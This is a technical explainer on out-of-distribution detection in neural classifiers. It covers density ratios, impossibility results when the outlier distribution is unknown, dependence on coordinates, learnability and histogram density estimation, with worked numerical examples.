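# Estimating the density of out-of-distribution data from an unknown source: histogram approximations and their limits

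## What an outlier detector needs to know, and which part is missing

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether each input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. It is needed because a classifier gives an answer for every input. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of woven fabric as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier and holds such inputs back. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) already treated novel inputs as an important potential source of error in networks meant for industry.

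In-distribution (ID) data for the cat-and-dog network are photographs from the same distribution as its training set, which means cats and dogs of the breeds, poses and lighting that the training photographs cover. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from any other distribution. The fabric and a fox are both outliers.

### From activations to a score

A neural network processes an input in layers of units. For each input, a unit outputs one number, called its activation. The penultimate layer is the last one before the network computes its class scores. In the smaller of the image classifiers that Sun, Guo and Li (2021) used in *ReAct*, this layer has 512 units, so the network reduces every picture to a list of 512 numbers.

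The network uses that list to compute a class score, or logit, for each class. To get each score, it multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

As a measure of familiarity, the highest softmax probability discards useful information about the overall level of the class scores. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the fabric scores 3 and −1. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 4 in both cases, so both pictures come out as 98% cat. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. It is about 6.02 for the cat and 3.02 for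 the fabric, and a low value suggests an outlier. (The paper defines energy with a minus sign in front and then thresholds its negative, which is equivalent.) In one pair of real images from the paper's tests, an in-distribution photograph and an outlier showing a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Training tends to raise the energy score of ID data, because the training objective rewards a high score for the correct class, but ordinary training doesn't determine the score an outlier will get. Sun and colleagues found that outliers often produced unusually high activations in a few units, which inflated the class scores, so they capped every activation at a fixed value. This cap is an example of a shaping function, which is applied to each activation before scoring to separate ID scores from OOD scores. The best shaping function depends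 on how the activations of both ID and OOD inputs are distributed.

### Densities and histograms

A probability density describes how a continuous quantity, such as an activation, is distributed over its possible values. The area under the density between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them, and the total area is 1. Below, p_in is the density of ID data and p_out is the density of outliers, over either whole inputs or a single activation, depending on the context.

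The simplest way to estimate a density from samples is with a histogram, which counts the samples in each bin. Suppose one unit outputs these activations for ten ID photographs: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8. If we divide the range from 0 to 2 into four bins of width 0.5, the bins hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 samples. Dividing each count by the number of samples times the bin width (10 × 0.5 = 5) gives estimated densities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each density by the bin width gives probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which match the share of samples in each bin.

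The histogram has obvious weaknesses. Its estimate is zero for every activation above 2, although an eleventh photograph might well produce one. With too few bins, the histogram smooths away real structure, and with too many, most bins are empty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tells students that no rule for choosing the number of bins works every time. A histogram of one unit also estimates only the marginal density, which is the density of that unit's activation alone. The joint density of all 512 activations includes how they vary together, and estimating it takes far more data.

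### The density ratio

Suppose for the moment that both densities are known. The density ratio at a point x is

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

and a detector can flag x as an outlier whenever r(x) exceeds some threshold. A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that nothing beats this rule. Call it a false alarm when a detector flags an ID input. Among all detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one that thresholds the density ratio catches the largest share of outliers. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use the lemma to argue that the ratio is the principled score for this problem and no mere patch for detectors that fail.

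Flagging a region of activations catches the outliers that fall in it but also raises a false alarm for every ID input that falls there. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a detector therefore catches the most outliers by first flagging the regions with the most outliers per ID input.

Take one activation with three bins of equal width:

| Activation | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | Density ratio |
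|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Middle | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| High | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |

Suppose the detector may raise false alarms on at most 20% of ID inputs. If it uses only p_in, it first flags the low bin, which is the rarest for ID data. This bin contains 15% of ID inputs and 5% of the outliers. The detector can reach the 20% limit by also flagging a random quarter of the inputs in the next rarest bin, which raises the share of outliers it catches to 22.5%. (The formal version of the lemma in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) allows random choices of this kind.) A detector that uses the ratio flags only the high bin and catches 70% of the outliers at the same false alarm rate.

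This ranking doesn't depend on how common outliers are. An input with a high activation has a 78% chance of being an outlier if outliers make up half of all inputs, and a 3.4% chance if they make up one in a hundred. The sensible threshold changes, but inputs in the high bin are still more likely to be outliers than inputs in the other two.

Outliers can even occur where ID data are densest. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) gives a toy case in which ID data and outliers both follow normal distributions centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The ID density p_in is highest at 0, but the density ratio there is 10. At 1, p_in is lower and the ratio is practically zero. A detector that uses only p_in would wrongly flag 1 before 0.

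Knowing p_in is enough if outliers are spread evenly. In that case p_out is a constant, the ratio is that constant divided by p_in, and ranking inputs by low p_in is the same as ranking them by the ratio. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) make this argument in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but they also point out that densities depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if an activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its square is not, because the squares are concentrated near 0. "Evenly spread" is therefore an assumption about a particular scale. The density ratio does not have this problem, since a smooth, reversible change of scale multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels.

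### FPR95 and AUROC

Published comparisons of detectors mostly report two numbers. One is FPR95, the share of outliers that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. For example, suppose a detector accepts photographs with an energy score of 5.0 or more. If it accepts nineteen of twenty ID photographs and three of ten photographs of fabric, its FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. The name can mislead because it treats ID inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts rather than a false alarm about an ID input.

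AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random outlier, so it needs no threshold. Suppose three ID photographs have energy scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two fabric outliers have scores of 6 and 3. The ID photograph has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

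Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the density ratio is the best possible score on both FPR95 and AUROC. The two measures can rank imperfect scores differently, because FPR95 is computed at a single threshold while AUROC covers all of them. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with the energy score on one network, with house numbers as the outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC got slightly worse, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

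A detector that uses a network's activations can't reliably separate outliers from training data if their activations overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training classes, reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped heavily. Even the exact density ratio over these activations would miss many of the dogs.

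### The density without samples

Training data are samples from p_in, and a developer who wants a better estimate can often collect more of them. ID data are also enough to set the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The developer has no comparable samples from p_out. Paplhám and colleagues describe the task as benchmarks pose it, where unlabelled samples from both distributions are available because the experimenters chose the outliers. Someone who deploys the cat-and-dog classifier does not know whether the next strange picture will be a fabric, a fox or static from a broken camera. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains more generally that the true p_out would have to represent every possible class outside the training data.

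Researchers also disagree about what p_out should cover. For example, a network trained only on photographs might be given a pencil drawing of a dog. Under the definition in *COOkeD* (2025), the drawing is in-distribution because it shows a known class, which the classifier should be able to handle; only new classes count as OOD. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution, which includes the drawing. Valdenegro-Toro even includes dog breeds that are missing from the training set. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that the ambiguity leads people to overestimate their progress, and they distinguish four types of OOD data. The choice of definition affects test results, because a detector that flags the drawing has raised a false alarm under *COOkeD*'s definition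 but correctly detected an outlier under the survey's.

The lemma does not help here because it compares two fully specified densities. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searches for new physics, notes that when the alternative is not specified, no single detector is the most powerful against all the possibilities. The three-bin table shows why. If we swap the outlier shares of the low and high bins, the rule that caught 70% of the outliers now catches 5%, even though the ID data have not changed. Something similar happens in real networks. When Li and colleagues selected the combinations of activations that best exposed one set of outliers, detection improved for that set but worsened for others. There are also formal impossibility results. According to Järve and colleagues' summary, a theorem by Fang and colleagues rules out perfect learning of a universal detector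 from ID data alone.

Researchers who want to use the ratio, or to approximate it, have responded in four ways:

- They borrow the test outliers, building p_out from the very kind of outlier on which they will test the detector; a histogram made this way is an oracle histogram, and a deployed detector would not have it.
- They assume a shape for p_out, as Sun and colleagues did when they modelled activations as a bell curve with its negative values set to zero.
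- They drop the term and score inputs by p_in alone, which, as Lin and Gu point out, amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly.
- They use substitute samples, such as the English Wikipedia text with which Lin and Gu stood in for the unfamiliar requests that a dialogue system might receive.

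## What can be proved when the outlier distribution is unknown

Even a developer who knows p_in exactly cannot guarantee that a detector will catch any outliers. Suppose a detector rejects a fraction a of ID inputs, and the outliers follow the ID distribution restricted to the inputs it accepts. Then p_out equals p_in/(1 − a) where the detector accepts and zero where it rejects, so the detector accepts every outlier.

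This argument applies to any detector, no matter how much data was used to build it. The best detector for the three-bin table flagged only high activations, which make up 20% of ID inputs. If 18.75% of the outliers had low activations and 81.25% had middle ones, the same ratio as in the ID data, the detector would catch none of them.

Outliers like these are hard to detect because they closely resemble ID data. If a is 5%, even a detector that used the exact density ratio would catch only 5.3% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the original detector can also miss outliers that do not closely resemble ID data. Suppose all the outliers fall in a part of the accepted region that contains only 1% of ID inputs. A detector designed for them could catch every one with false alarms on 1% of ID inputs, while the original detector would still catch none.

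### Failure at every threshold

The outliers in this argument evade a detector at one threshold, but a different threshold might catch some of them. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a result that covers all thresholds. It applies to detectors that judge each input by a single score alone. They assume that different inputs can share a score, which is normally true when a detector reduces 512 activations to one number.

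The proof moves probability between inputs that have the same score. Suppose ID data consist of four equally likely photographs, two with a score of 3 and two with a score of 7. If the outliers consist of one photograph from each pair, both equally likely, then half of them score 3 and half score 7, as in the ID data. At any threshold, the detector flags the same fraction of outliers and ID data, so its AUROC is 50%.

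Knowing the true p_in does not guarantee that outliers can be detected. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, ID data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. They create outliers by moving each sample onto a diagonal line through the centre while keeping its distance, and therefore its p_in, the same. The line and the round cloud are easy to tell apart on a plot, but a detector that scores points by p_in does no better than chance.

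Zhang and colleagues conclude that every score gives up some ability to detect one set of outliers in exchange for detecting another. In their view, comparing scores is useful only after researchers specify which outliers matter.

They also prove that no detector can be perfect if outliers sometimes fall where ID data occur. In the three-bin table, with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, the lowest possible error rate is 25%, even when both densities are known exactly. The detector that achieves it flags only the high bin, so it misses 30% of the outliers and wrongly flags 20% of ID inputs.

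### Uniform outliers and the reference distribution

Detectors that flag inputs with low p_in do not explicitly choose p_out. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace this method to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* and report that Bishop interpreted the method as a density ratio with a uniform outlier density.

The uniform assumption also determines the threshold. Let π be the share of outliers among all inputs. To make the fewest errors, a detector should flag x when π p_out(x) is greater than (1 − π) p_in(x). If the outliers are uniform over a region of volume V, p_out is 1/V there and the rule becomes

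p_in(x) < π / ((1 − π)V).

In the histogram of ten photographs, activations ran from 0 to 2, so V is 2. If half of all inputs are outliers, the threshold is 0.5 and the detector flags the two upper bins, whose densities are 0.4 and 0.2. If a tenth are outliers, the threshold is about 0.06 and the detector flags none of the four bins. No probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range, so V must be finite, and the developer must choose a region as well as a shape for the outlier distribution.

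*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) replaces the uniform density with any known reference distribution, μ. It defines h(x), the density of ID data relative to μ, as p_in(x) divided by the density of μ at x. An input is called anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ, so choosing μ and ρ means choosing a model of the anomalies. The paper points out that many popular density estimators implicitly make μ uniform, which leaves only ρ to choose.

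Changing μ can change which inputs look anomalous. With a uniform μ, the four bins in the histogram have h values of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the bin with the highest activations is the most anomalous. If μ instead puts 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of its probability in the bins, the values are 0.8, 1, 2 and 1. The bin with the lowest activations is then the most anomalous, although it contains more ID photographs than any other.

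Steinwart and colleagues also show that an ordinary classifier can find the region where h exceeds ρ. The developer draws artificial samples from μ and trains the classifier to separate them from ID samples. If ID samples make up a share s of the combined data, the probability that a sample at x is ID is

s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s).

This is above one half exactly when h(x) exceeds (1 − s)/s, so the developer sets s to 1/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 1, the two sets of samples should be the same size. The result justifies an older practice of training detectors on artificial anomalies, and it lets developers measure a detector's error on test data. But the error is relative to μ, so a detector with a low error may still miss outliers that follow another distribution.

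Scoring by p_in can give a useful guarantee even if the outliers are only roughly uniform. Suppose p_out is nowhere more than c times the uniform density on some region. A detector that accepts a fraction v of the region's volume then accepts at most a fraction cv of the outliers. For example, if c is 3 and v is 10%, it accepts at most 30% of them. Among detectors that accept 95% of ID inputs, the one that thresholds p_in accepts the smallest volume, because it accepts only the places where p_in is highest. It therefore has the lowest bound on the fraction of outliers accepted. The bound is useless for tightly clustered outliers, because they need a large c.

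### How a change of coordinates reverses a ranking

Volume and uniformity both depend on how the developer measures the inputs. Suppose an activation x lies between 0 and 1, and a developer records z = f(x) instead, where f is smooth and increasing. The two scales carry the same information, but the density changes:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / f′(x).

The derivative f′(x) measures how much the new scale stretches the old one around x. Stretching spreads the same probability over a longer interval, which lowers the density.

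Let the ID density be 2x and the outliers be uniform, with density 1. The table compares two activations, 0.4 and 0.8, on three scales.

| Scale | p_in at 0.4 | p_in at 0.8 | Density ratio at 0.4 | Density ratio at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| x⁴ | 3.13 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

On the original scale, a detector that uses only p_in ranks 0.4 as the more unusual activation. Squaring the activations makes p_in constant, so the detector cannot rank them. Raising the original activations to the fourth power reverses the ranking. The density ratio is the same on all three scales.

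Le Lan and Dinh prove that this happens in higher dimensions too. If p_in is positive everywhere on a convex space, an invertible change of coordinates can give each point x any density s(x) the developer chooses, provided s is continuous and stays above some positive minimum. The change replaces just one coordinate with the integral of p_in/s along that coordinate. The derivative of the new coordinate is p_in/s, so the new density is p_in divided by p_in/s, which equals s.

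Some developers train a network to map its inputs to a standard distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose dense regions they know. This does not remove the problem, because in two or more dimensions Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. It rotates a small neighbourhood about its centre until the two points have swapped places.

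Another of their examples uses an image of 15,625 pixels, most of them near-black, with a few white specks. The near-black pixels are spread over many shades, which lowers their density to about 0.001, the same as the white pixels. One dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A viewer would see the white specks as anomalies, but a detector with a perfect model of the pixel density flags only the dark grey.

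A histogram's density estimate depends on the scale of the activations. If the bin edges scale with the activations, each bin keeps its share of samples, but its width changes and so does its estimated density. A developer could instead score each input by the share of samples in its bin. Rescaling the activations would not change this score, but it would depend on where the developer had put the edges.

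Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a detector's decisions should not depend on which reversible representation of the data it uses. appliedAI TransferLab reports that reviewers for the ICLR 2020 machine-learning conference rejected their paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Zhang and colleagues object more narrowly that a point with zero ID density still has zero density after any reversible change, so it cannot come to rank above an ID point. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes image densities positive everywhere. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute over why generative models fail at detecting out-of-distribution data.

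The dependence on coordinates can also help a detector because, as Järve and colleagues point out, some representations make the outliers uniform. For a single activation with a positive outlier density, a developer could obtain such a representation by replacing each value with the share of outliers below it. The ID density on this new scale equals p_in/p_out on the old one. But the developer would need p_out, which is unknown, to build the new scale.

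### Learning a detector from samples

The results so far assume that p_in is known exactly. In practice, a developer has a finite number of ID samples and needs to know how many are enough. Fang and colleagues formalised this question, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended their results.

In this framework, a domain is a pair of distributions, one for ID data and one for outliers. The learner knows the collection of possible domains but not which one it faces, and it samples only from the ID distribution. At test time, a fraction π of inputs are outliers, and the detector's risk is its overall error rate.

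Detection is uniformly learnable if a fixed number of ID samples is enough for every domain in the collection. For any margin ε and failure probability δ, a learner using at most some number N(ε, δ) of samples must get within ε of the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Garov and Chaudhuri add a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. The learner must reach the same accuracy and eventually stop, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the domain.

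A natural assumption is that ID data and outliers never overlap, so a perfect detector exists. Garov and Chaudhuri report that Fang and colleagues showed detection is still not uniformly learnable under this assumption if the learner chooses from a class of detectors with limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that learning to detect outliers can remain impossible even under the weaker standard and with no limit on the class of detectors, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues.

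A finite sample is consistent with too many domains. For example, a domain might consist of two million points scattered at random between 0 and 1, with a random half of them ID inputs and the rest outliers. A learner that draws 100 ID samples will almost certainly see no point twice, so its data look like samples from a uniform distribution. It cannot tell which of the remaining points are outliers. If it accepts everything, it misses every outlier, and if it accepts only the points it has seen, it wrongly rejects nearly all ID inputs. Drawing more samples does not solve the problem in general, because another domain can have even more points.

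Garov and Chaudhuri then add further assumptions, with these results:

| Assumption in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Outliers are more than a distance τ from ID data | Yes | Yes, if the ID regions have a common size limit |
| All ID densities, or all outlier densities, obey a smoothness limit | Yes | Yes, if the ID regions have a common size limit |
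| The ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The ID region is convex and ID data have a density | Yes | No, even with a size limit |

A simple detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of an ID sample. Under the distance assumption, it never accepts an outlier, and it raises fewer false alarms as the samples fill the ID region. If the ID activations lie in an interval of length 10 and τ is 0.5, we can divide the interval into 20 cells of width 0.5. The detector can raise a false alarm only in a cell without a sample. After n draws, a cell with probability p is still empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected false alarm rate. This is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. About 740 samples are therefore enough to keep the expected rate below 1%, whatever the ID distribution. With two activations,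 each in an interval of length 10, the same calculation gives 841 cells and about 31,000 samples.

A smoothness limit on p_out works similarly. It requires the densities at any two points to differ by at most C times a fixed power of the distance between them. The outlier density is zero at every ID sample, because the distributions do not overlap, so it must be small nearby. If C and the power are both 1, the density is at most 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 from an ID sample. A detector can therefore accept a small neighbourhood around each sample without letting in many outliers.

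The convexity assumption restricts the ID data instead. A convex region contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points, so a detector can accept everything between the ID samples. The assumption seems a poor fit for a network that separates cats from dogs, because activations halfway between those of a typical cat and a typical dog would have to count as ID.

The distance assumption is more realistic for some data and networks than for others. Garov and Chaudhuri think it holds for many popular benchmarks, including one that pairs ImageNet photographs with a set of outliers called ImageNet-O. But it fails for the network described earlier whose activations for dogs and cats overlapped. Distances also depend on how the coordinates are scaled, so a margin of 0.5 on one scale may be much smaller on another.

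Other guarantees require extra data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), for example, guarantees a chosen detection rate if the developer also has a sample that contains some outliers and knows an upper limit on the share of outliers in it.

### Outliers that nobody chose to defeat the detector

The impossibility proofs use the worst outliers for each detector, but outliers in ordinary use, such as a fabric photograph given to a cat-and-dog classifier, are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties and because the detectors face "average-case" samples. This is a good reason not to read the theorems as predictions that detectors will fail in use, though it is weaker when an attacker can choose the inputs.

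A guarantee about the average case still requires an assumption about which outliers are likely. Suppose a developer lists several possible outlier densities and gives each a probability. For any detector, the average share of outliers it catches equals the share it would catch if the outliers came from the probability-weighted average of these densities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that does best on average thresholds the ratio of this averaged density to p_in.

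In the three-bin table, suppose the outlier shares of the low and high bins are equally likely to be 5% and 70% or 70% and 5%. The averaged shares are then 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. With false alarms limited to 20% of ID inputs, the best detector flags the whole low bin and a random quarter of the high bin, as a detector using only p_in would. It catches 46.9% of outliers on average, compared with 37.5% for a detector that flags only the high bin. But if the original table is right, it catches only 22.5%.

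## How accurate a histogram can be, in one dimension and in many

Even if a developer has samples of both in-distribution data and outliers like those the detector will encounter, the histograms built from them will contain errors. The size of those errors depends on the bin width, the number of samples and the number of activations.

### Error and bin width in one dimension

Let f be the true density of one activation, and let a histogram sort n samples into bins of width h. If a bin has true probability q, the number of samples that fall in it has mean nq and variance nq(1 − q). The histogram divides that number by nh, so its density estimate has mean q/h and variance

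q(1 − q) / (nh²).

In the histogram of ten photographs, the lowest bin held four photographs and had an estimated density of 0.8. If the bin's true probability is 40%, the standard deviation of that estimate is 0.31. With another ten photographs, the bin could well hold two or six, giving an estimate of 0.4 or 1.2.

The second kind of error is bias. The mean of the estimate, q/h, is the average density over the bin, but the developer wants the density at a particular activation. Narrow bins have little bias because the density changes little inside them, but high variance because they hold few samples.

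To get the total error, square the gap between the estimate and f, and integrate it over all activations. For narrow bins, 1 − q is close to 1 and the variance at x is about f(x)/(nh). Since f integrates to 1, the variance adds up to about 1/(nh). For the bias, treat the density inside a bin as a straight line with slope f′. At a distance u from the bin's midpoint, the average density misses the true one by f′u, and the average of u² across the bin is h²/12. The expected total is therefore about

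1/(nh) + (h²/12)R, where R = ∫ f′(x)² dx.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Estimating Distributions and Densities* (2011), a set of lecture notes, gives both terms and finds the width that minimises their sum:

h = (6/R)^(1/3) n^(−1/3).

A density that changes steeply has a large R and needs narrow bins. At the best bin width, the error is about 0.83 R^(1/3) n^(−2/3), and two thirds of it comes from variance. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many samples. A developer who knew the density's family, such as normal, would need only ten times as many, because the error in estimating a few parameters typically falls as 1/n.

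### Rules for choosing the width

The best width depends on R, and R depends on the density that the developer is trying to estimate. Scott (1979), in *On Optimal and Data-Based Histograms*, got round this by using the R of a normal distribution, which is 1/(4√π σ³) for standard deviation σ. With the sample's standard deviation s in place of σ, the width becomes

h = 3.49 s n^(−1/3).

Freedman and Diaconis (1981), in *On the histogram as a density estimator*, are the source of the other common rule. It uses the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the sample:

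h = 2 IQR n^(−1/3).

A few extreme activations can inflate s but barely move the quartiles. The software documentation in Astropy's *freedman_bin_width* recommends the rule for this robustness.

The exponential density e^(−x) is highest at 0 and has a long tail. Its standard deviation is 1, its IQR is 1.10 and its R is 1/2. For 1,000 activations drawn from it, the best bin width is 0.229. Scott's rule gives 0.349 and the Freedman–Diaconis rule gives 0.220, which by the error formula lead to about 21% and less than 1% more error than the best width, respectively. Scott's rule does worse because the exponential density is steeper near 0 than a normal density with the same standard deviation.

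Software defaults can be much worse than either rule. Wand's *Data-Based Choice of Histogram Bin Width* found that the defaults in most common statistical packages were far from optimal for large samples. Sturges' rule, a widely used default, sets the number of bins to 1 + log₂ n. For 1.28 million samples, it gives about 21 bins whatever the shape of the density, while Scott's rule would give several hundred for exponential activations.

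Cross-validation avoids reference densities altogether. It tries several widths and scores each by how well a histogram built without one sample predicts that sample. Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation* gives the score as

2/((n − 1)h) − ((n + 1)/((n − 1)h)) × (sum of the squared bin shares),

where lower is better. For the ten photographs, with activations between 0 and 2, the score is −0.29 with four bins, −0.49 with two and −0.50 with one. Cross-validation therefore chooses a single bin, which makes the estimated density flat. Ten samples are too few to support even the rough shape that the four-bin histogram seemed to have.

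Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so a unit may output exactly 0 for a large share of photographs. According to the same lecture notes, cross-validation chooses a bandwidth of zero when the data contain ties. The Freedman–Diaconis rule also gives a bin width of zero if more than three quarters of the activations are 0, because both quartiles are then 0. A developer can record the share of exact zeros separately and build the histogram from the remaining activations.

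All these rules minimise squared error, which depends on the scale of the activations. The L1 error, the area between the estimated and true densities, does not change under a smooth, reversible change of scale. Half the L1 error is the largest error the estimate can make about the probability of any region. Devroye and Lugosi (2004), in *Bin Width Selection for Histograms*, propose a way to choose the bin width that is optimal for L1 error in any dimension, under a mild condition on the tails of the density.

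### From one activation to 2,048

A joint histogram divides the space of all d activations into cubes with sides of length h. If each activation lies between 0 and 1, there are about (1/h)^d cubes. With two bins per activation, 20 activations give 1,048,576 cubes, nearly one for every image in a training set of 1.28 million. *Statistical Learning Theory* (University of Wisconsin, 2011) notes that when bins greatly outnumber samples, most bins are empty and estimation is impossible.

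The derivation in one dimension carries over with one important change. If the density changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias is at most Lh√d, because no two points in a cube are more than h√d apart. The variance is at most C/(nh^d) for some constant C, because a cube's volume is h^d. The total error is then at most

L²h²d + C/(nh^d).

The best h shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)), and the error shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)). For d = 1, the error shrinks as n^(−2/3), matching the previous calculation. As d grows, the exponent in the error approaches zero.

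Kernel estimates are somewhat more accurate than histograms on smooth densities. A kernel estimate places a small bump over each sample and averages the bumps, so it has no bin edges. If the density has bounded second derivatives, the bias is of order h², compared with order h for a histogram, and the error shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)).

No estimator can beat these rates for every density in the same smoothness class. For at least one density in the class, its error shrinks no faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β is roughly the number of derivatives the class assumes. Setting β to 1 gives the histogram rate, and 2 gives the kernel rate. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) calls this bound Stone's minimax rate, after the statistician Charles Stone. It also traces the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to Richard Bellman's 1961 work on dynamic programming.

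ImageNet, the photograph collection mentioned earlier, has about 1.28 million training images in its standard version. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer. Ignoring all constants, the rates for this many images are:

| Estimate | d = 1 | d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 0.000085 | 0.986 |
| Kernel | 0.000013 | 0.973 |

With a single image, every cell of this table would be 1. In 2,048 dimensions, using all 1,280,000 images lowers the histogram's rate by 1.4%. Halving the rate would take 2^1,025 (a 309-digit number) times as many images, compared with 2.8 times as many in one dimension. These figures compare rates of improvement and don't estimate the actual error, which also depends on the constants.

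The problem is already serious in far fewer dimensions. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, discusses how many samples a kernel estimate needs in d dimensions to match its error with 100 samples in one dimension. If the constants are equal, it needs 100^((d+4)/5). The same reasoning gives 100^((d+2)/3) for a histogram.

| Dimensions | Samples for a kernel estimate | Samples for a histogram |
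|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 631 | 2,154 |
| 5 | 3,981 | 46,416 |
| 8 | 63,096 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 398,107 | 100 million |

Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation has a better-known table that includes the constants. It lists how many samples a kernel estimate needs to keep the relative mean squared error below 0.1 at the centre of a standard normal distribution. The estimate needs 4 samples in one dimension, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten. This test is favourable because samples are most plentiful at the centre, whereas a detector also needs the density in the tails.

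In *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021) simulated 50 data sets of 100,000 samples each and varied the dimension of one set of variables from 1 to 11. When every variable mattered, their estimates became poor beyond five dimensions, and they knew of no classical kernel method that avoids the problem.

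The lower bounds describe the worst density in a class, and real activations may be much easier to estimate. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that minimax theory does not show how often an estimator beats its worst case. This gives some reason to hope that estimators that exploit structure in the data will do better than the bounds. There is less reason to hope for this with ordinary kernel estimates, because their slow rate holds for almost any density, according to the same textbook.

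### Why ratios are harder than densities

A detector based on the density ratio needs two estimates, and dividing one by the other magnifies their errors where ID data are rare. Suppose a bin contains k_in of n_in ID samples and k_out of n_out outliers. The estimated ratio is

(k_out / n_out) / (k_in / n_in).

The volume of the bin cancels, so the formula is the same in any number of dimensions.

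The sampling error is easiest to follow on a log scale. A count in a bin of small probability has a variance about equal to its mean. A small change of Δ in a count k changes log k by about Δ/k, so the variance of log k is roughly k/k², or 1/k. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the log ratio ≈ 1/k_in + 1/k_out.

If a bin contains 4 ID inputs and 25 outliers, the log of the estimated ratio of outlier to ID density has a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The ratio is then uncertain by a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7. If the ID and outlier samples each contain 100 inputs, the estimated ratio is 6.25, with a range of about 3.6 to 10.7 at one standard deviation and 2.1 to 18 at two.

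The smaller count causes nearly all of this uncertainty. With unlimited outliers but still 4 ID samples in the bin, the factor would fall only from 1.71 to 1.65. k_in tends to be smallest in the bins that a detector should flag. At the FPR95 threshold, these bins hold about 50 of 1,000 ID samples. If ten bins share those 50 equally, each ratio has an uncertainty factor of about 1.6 from the ID counts alone.

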